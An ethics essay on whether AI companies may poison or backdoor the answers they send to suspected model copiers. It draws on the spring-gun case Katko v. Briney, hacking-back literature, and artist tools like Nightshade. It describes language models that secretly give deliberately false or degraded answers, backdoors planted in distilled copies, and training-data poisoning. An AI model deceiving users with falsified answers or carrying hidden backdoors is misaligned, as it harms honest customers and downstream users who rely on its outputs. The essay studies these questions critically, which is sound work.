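Suppose a chef suspects a regular customer of stealing recipes for a rival restaurant. The customer asks what is in a sauce, and the chef says butter when it is goose fat. The rival's sauce will be worse, but few people would say the chef had wronged the thief. Deceiving a thief to protect what they are trying to steal is therefore not the main moral problem with poisoned answers.

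Someone who breaks a rule doesn't lose all protection. If a chef protects a recipe by listing a false ingredient that makes diners ill, the theft of the recipe doesn't excuse it. A backdoor built to make the copy fail in use is closer to that ingredient than an answer that is useless for training the copy. The argument that copiers are responsible for the harm because they chose to copy is also weaker against someone who bought the transcripts from a reseller.

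### The shotgun in the farmhouse

A well-known American case concerns a trap set to protect property. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into repeatedly for about ten years, despite boarded windows and "no trespass" signs. In June 1967, the Brineys tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Five weeks later, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and lost part of his leg.

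Katko pleaded guilty to theft, but a jury still awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict. The court explained that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure someone. It quoted a rule from a legal reference work that an owner may not do with a device what they couldn't do in person, even if they post a warning. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) section makes it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure someone.

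The rule about devices applies to poisoned answers. If an owner's engineers may not walk into a rival's laboratory and corrupt its model, it is hard to see why they should be allowed to send answers designed to corrupt it.

Poisoned answers are also automatic, like the shotgun. Lin (2016), in *Ethics of Hacking Back*, sets out the case for and against counterattacks without taking a side. He objects to booby traps because they go off without anyone checking who is there, so the victim might be a lost child. He thinks hacking back is different because it rarely threatens life, and because innocent people don't get through a company's cyberdefences by accident. The second reason doesn't apply to a model that the public pays to use. Unlike the owner of the boarded-up farmhouse, the model's owner has invited nearly everyone who uses it.

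The comparison with the farmhouse fails in two ways, one of which favours the model's owner. The court put human safety above property, but the thief's spoiled model is itself only property, so the ruling doesn't forbid reasonable force that damages only the thief's belongings.

The other difference counts against the owner, because a spring gun injures someone who enters the house, whereas a thief may pass a poisoned answer on to others. Poisoning a model is closer to what the Brineys would have done by coating the jars with a toxic chemical. Katko might then have sold a jar to a neighbour who had no part in the break-in and stored food in it.

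One judge, Larson, dissented. He thought the Brineys' liability should depend on whether they had meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten one. His view would help an owner who plants a watermark that was meant to be harmless but has an unexpected side effect, though not one who designs a backdoor to do damage.

### When nobody else will stop the copying

Self-defence is easiest to justify when no help is coming. Lin describes the idea that citizens give up the right to use force in return for the state's protection, and may regain some of that right if the state fails to protect them. A company can make this argument when a foreign laboratory copies its model through thousands of false accounts. The company may not know whom to sue, the laboratory can ignore a court order, and new accounts soon replace the banned ones.

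Even if the owner can't turn to a court, harmful answers may not be necessary, because the owner may have gentler options, such as refusing requests, hiding reasoning traces and checking customers' identities. If Anthropic's open measures reduced harvesting by 90 to 99 percent, as the company claims, harmful answers would be needed only against the remaining harvesting.

Despite the other measures, copiers may still collect millions of exchanges, and hiding the reasoning doesn't protect ordinary answers. The owner can cite these gaps to justify poisoning, but the poison would have to work where the other measures failed. In several experiments, copiers recovered much of the accuracy their models had lost by cleaning up the poisoned text or adding reinforcement learning. If poison harms people without preventing the theft, the owner can't call it necessary.

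Himma (2004), in *Targeting the innocent*, considers a principle that lets someone infringe an innocent person's rights when this is necessary for a much greater good. He argues that victims of hacking usually can't rely on it because they can't predict how an aggressive countermeasure will affect other people, and so lack good reason to believe that the benefit will be large enough.

A model's owner can predict the effects of retaliating better than most victims of hacking can, because they can spend months testing poisoned answers on their own student models. But they can't test those answers on the copier's model, and they don't know what the copier's customers will use that model for.

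### Who bears the harm?

To judge whether harmful answers are a proportionate response, an owner has to count the harm to everyone, including people who had no part in the theft. Suppose copying would cost the owner $2 million in sales, and harmful answers would cost the copier about as much by making the copy useless. That seems proportionate if the copier discovers the damage in testing and abandons the model. But if 50 clinics are already using the copy to decide which patients need urgent care, the owner has to weigh lost sales against the risk of a missed heart attack.

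A defence that distinguishes thieves from bystanders well would spare both honest customers and the copy's users. Lin argues that defenders needn't always be certain who is attacking them. For example, police may use force against someone coerced into a robbery, because that person is dangerous whether or not they are to blame. But a hospital wrongly flagged by a detector isn't a danger to anyone. Extraction also tends to take days or weeks, so the owner usually has time to suspend an account and investigate.

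Deliberately harmful answers can also affect innocent people. Hackers often route attacks through innocent people's hijacked computers, and Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, points out that tracing an attack usually means trespassing on those computers too. Similarly, if a copier relays real customers' questions, as Moonshot allegedly did, the owner's harmful answers could reach those customers.

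The owner's best reply about the copy's users is that the copier is responsible for them, because the copier had no right to use the answers and chose to sell a model trained on them. Lin similarly says that a mugging victim who fights back may help to cause further injuries without being to blame for them.

But the owner knows about the poison, and the copier may not. The owner may be the only person who could warn the copy's users, but warning them would reveal the defence. If a backdoor is supposed to ruin the copy's reputation by making it fail the people who rely on it, the harm to them is a means rather than a side effect. Many moral philosophers think harming bystanders as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. By that standard, poison that shows up in the copier's own tests is easier to justify than poison that stays hidden until customers are using the model.

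### Stopping a theft or punishing one

Lin compares pursuing a hacker after an attack to shooting at a robber who is running away. He regards this as closer to justice than to self-defence, and usually a matter for the police. Altering answers while someone is copying a model interferes with a theft in progress, so it is closer to self-defence than triggering a backdoor a year later, which can't undo the copying.

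The owner could argue that the wrong continues as long as the copy takes customers. Lin leaves open whether a delayed response can still be self-defence when the threat persists. But a year's delay gives the owner time to go to court, where the trigger could serve as evidence rather than cause harm.

Societies usually leave punishment to someone other than the victim. An owner who poisons answers writes the rule, decides who has broken it and punishes them without hearing their side. The owner may also profit when a rival's product fails. A victim's judgement can also go wrong. In the farmhouse case, Edward Briney said he had acted because he was "mad and tired of being tormented", and the jury found that the couple had acted with malice.

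Businesses judge their own customers every day. A shop, for example, can ban a suspected shoplifter without a trial, but an innocent shopper knows about the ban, can complain to the manager and can shop elsewhere. Secretly poisoned answers are harder to challenge and to undo, so there is more reason for someone independent to decide whether a customer should receive them.

Lin uses "vigilante" for people who take action when a court could reliably help them, or who use more force than they need, so an owner who acts alone isn't necessarily one. He also suggests that a judge could supervise counterattacks by approving them in advance, or by reviewing them afterwards if there was no time to ask. An owner could similarly ask a judge for permission to alter the answers sent to a particular group of accounts. A large copying campaign can last for weeks, so there might be enough time to get approval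 first.

### Deterrence and trust

Poisoning a small share of answers might deter a lot of copying, because the copier would have to check every answer to find the false ones. Suppose a copier has stored a million answers and believes that 1 percent of them are false. At two cents per check, finding the 10,000 false answers would cost $20,000. If the copier instead discards every answer that looks doubtful, the owner has protected those answers without damaging anyone's model.

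Lin thinks counterattacks might discourage criminals who want money, but probably not attackers with other motives. He adds that nobody can measure the effect while those who hack back do so in secret. The companies accused of distillation in 2026 sell AI products, so higher costs should matter to them, though perhaps less if a government wants them to succeed.

Honest customers would face the same uncertainty, often with fewer ways to resolve it. If the owner poisons the answers to only some accounts, a copier with 500 accounts can send the same question from several of them and compare the answers. A pharmacist with one account can't, and may have to check every important answer against another source.

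Poisoned answers are harder for customers to catch than a language model's ordinary mistakes. Customers catch many ordinary mistakes because an answer looks odd or changes when they ask again. An owner would design a poisoned answer to look right, and if the owner suspects the account, the next answer may be false too. This weakens an argument the owner might make, that customers already have to check for mistakes, so raising the error rate from, say, 5 percent to 5.01 percent hardly changes their risk. Customers may also forgive a company more readily for an unreliable product than for lying to them.

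### Could owners and copiers poison each other?

A rival that finds poison in its model might retaliate by poisoning the defender's training data. AI companies train on text from public websites, which almost anyone can publish. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI already use to poison training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect this data. They found false facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of its code samples. Even so, 93.6 percent of the samples passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 percent of real code.

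Zhang and colleagues have already found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive often used for training, and one page in FineWeb, a published training set. The numbers are tiny, and the study didn't show that the material had damaged any model. But the findings show that poison can end up in the training data of people its makers never had in mind.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI systems with poisoned scientific datasets. It kept the data off the public internet, protected it with a password, and advised everyone against carrying out such attacks. A model owner who returns poisoned answers to someone copying the model can't contain them in this way.

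Lin is sceptical of objections based on escalation. In 2016, he noted that two decades of international cyberattacks had not led to war, and he thinks it is wrong to blame victims for an attacker's next move. That is a good reply about blame, but an owner who expects retaliation still has to take it into account, because some of the damage would fall on people who use other companies' models.

### Would a worse copy be safer?

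Another argument for poisoning is that a bad copy might be less dangerous than a good one. A student model can learn a skill from its teacher without learning when to refuse. If someone copies a model's ability to find weaknesses in software and removes the safeguards, a worse copy is less useful to criminals.

The risk that a copy will lack safeguards is a better argument for withholding dangerous answers than for falsifying them. An owner who refuses to answer questions about cyberattacks keeps that knowledge out of the copy and deceives nobody. The effects of poisoning are less predictable. General poisoning makes the copy worse at harmless tasks too, training on wrong advice can make a model malicious in unrelated areas, and a backdoor barely reduces the copy's abilities. The argument also has no obvious limit, since a company could use it to justify sabotaging any rival whose safeguards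 it considered too weak.

The safety argument is more convincing when the poison targets a product that is harmful in itself. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that subtly alters images so that criminals can't easily use them to generate child abuse material. A public body is helping to develop the tool, and the people it hinders would be committing serious crimes. By contrast, a rival company may have broken a contract to train its chatbot, but the chatbot mostly does lawful and useful work.

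### The double standard

Many people find it hard to sympathise with AI companies that complain about copying. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* compares the accusations of February 2026 with the accusers' own conduct. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI was facing 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic had argued in court that it couldn't have licensed enough material to train a model like Claude "at any price". Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' behaviour differed from their own, but none had replied by publication.

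The usual answer is that one wrong doesn't justify another. Someone who robs a burglar has no better claim to the goods than the burglar had. The companies could also point to real differences. Their customers agree to terms before receiving any answers, and the accused laboratories allegedly opened thousands of false accounts. A copied model may also compete directly with the original, whereas Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on a work "does not prevent the sale" of it. Illustrators who have lost commissions to image generators may not accept that distinction.

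These replies defend the claim that copying a model is wrong, but they don't establish that these companies are the right ones to punish it. A court can rule fairly for a plaintiff with a bad record because the plaintiff isn't the judge. But when a model's owner decides alone, the owner's record is a reason to doubt the judgement.

A company can test its position by imagining the same tactic used against it. Suppose a newspaper planted subtle falsehoods on hidden web pages to damage any language model trained on its articles without permission. If the company would call this sabotage, it has to explain why its own poisoned answers are different. If it considers the tactic fair, it also has to accept that its own paying customers might be harmed.

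### Why artists get more sympathy

Many people accept poisoning when artists do it. *Glaze* (2023) presents a free program that makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator learns the wrong style from it. The program is meant to stop people from imitating a particular artist, and users had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June 2023.

The same group's second program, Nightshade, is more aggressive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed that fewer than 100 altered images could make the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw the wrong thing when given a particular word, such as a car when asked for a cow. When the researchers poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, the generator got much worse even at subjects they hadn't targeted, and scored below a simpler system from 2017.

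Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, suggests seeing it as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) defends poisoning as a response to unequal ownership of data, but insists that it isn't calling for vigilantism. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, however, warns that "polluting the well rarely hurts only one person".

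That warning applies to Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues designed to change the model for all its users. So sparing bystanders can't be the reason artists have a better reputation. Glaze is easier to defend on this point because it mainly hinders people who want to imitate the artist.

An AI company that alters its answers owes more to the people who receive them than an artist who alters a picture does, because customers have paid for those answers. The artist has promised nothing to the companies that collect the picture, and ordinary visitors see almost the same picture as before. Artists also don't have to guess who is a thief, because the changes do nothing to a model unless someone trains on the picture. Heather Zheng, one of the program's creators, says in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy* that "if you use the data ethically, your model is fine". A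 company that poisons its answers to suspicious accounts can't say the same to an honest customer whom its detector flagged by mistake.

Artists also have fewer alternatives than AI companies, which gives them a better claim of necessity. They can ask companies not to collect their work, but the Nightshade team told MediaNama (2024) that AI developers can ignore such requests "with zero consequences". Many artists in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) doubted that companies would comply, because the companies had already used people's work without consent and stood to make money from it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) observes that engineers spent decades building copy protection for large corporations and very little for individual artists. AI companies can close accounts, block requests, hire lawyers and ask their governments for help.

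Nightshade also leaves AI developers a fair alternative, which is to license the pictures they use. According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), its makers want to put "a small incremental price" on each picture taken without permission, so that paying for a licence becomes the better choice. People who copy a language model may not be able to buy a licence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic describes its ban on using Claude to build competing systems as standard in the industry.

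Sympathy for the weaker side may explain some of the remaining difference, but it doesn't show that the method is right. If a five-person start-up poisoned its answers because a giant company was copying its model, people might judge it less harshly than they would OpenAI. The start-up would also have fewer alternatives. But its honest customers would still be paying for false answers, and the copy's users would face the same risks.

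Poisoning for a good cause may still fail. The Nightshade team expected AI companies to find ways around the program. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later system, LightShed, that detects and removes the changes such programs make to images. The Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* predicts a race between the two sides.

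### The ethics of secrecy

Copiers use ordinary accounts, so an owner can't warn customers about a poisoned answer without warning copiers too. Secrecy is therefore very useful to the defence, but it also causes most of the moral harm because it leaves honest customers unwarned.

| Policy | What a copier learns | What an honest customer learns | Can a wrongly flagged customer object? |
|---|---|---|---|
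| Undisclosed degrading | Nothing, unless they detect it | Nothing, unless they detect it | No |
| Disclosed degrading, with unmarked answers | Some answers may be bad | Some answers may be bad | Only if they guess |
| Visible refusal | The owner blocked this request | The owner blocked this request | Yes |

Someone copying a model who can't tell which answers are poisoned can't discard them or work out what triggered the poisoning. But an honest customer who receives a poisoned answer can't tell either, so they can't warn people who relied on it or switch to another provider.

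If the policy is undisclosed, customers don't know that they risk receiving deliberately harmful answers. Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while its principle is secret. A defence that would stop working if customers knew about it fails this test.

Disclosing the policy is better than hiding it because customers can decide whether to accept the risk, and outsiders can criticise the policy. Disclosure also keeps much of the practical benefit, since a copier still doesn't know which answers are false. But customers don't know either, so they are still deceived each time they receive a false answer that looks normal.

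Disclosure also does little good if few people notice it. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, but Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them as "buried" in the system card, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation didn't mention them. Researchers complained about both the secrecy and the money they had spent on weakened answers. Dean Ball, a research fellow and writer, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade such work without telling the user.

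An owner could reduce the harm from secrecy without immediately warning copiers. An independent auditor could record every altered answer, check a sample of the flagged accounts, and make the owner notify and refund customers who turned out to be innocent. Someone other than the owner would then make some of the judgements. The audit wouldn't help a customer who acted on a false answer before the auditor reached their case.

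A notice to customers also can't justify every kind of harm. According to the authorities the court cited in the farmhouse case, a warning sign gives an owner no right to inflict an injury that would otherwise be wrong. People who use a copied model never see the original owner's terms, so they can't have accepted the risk of a backdoor.

A visible refusal avoids these problems, although copiers can probe it more easily. The refusal may annoy an honest customer, but they know they still need an answer.
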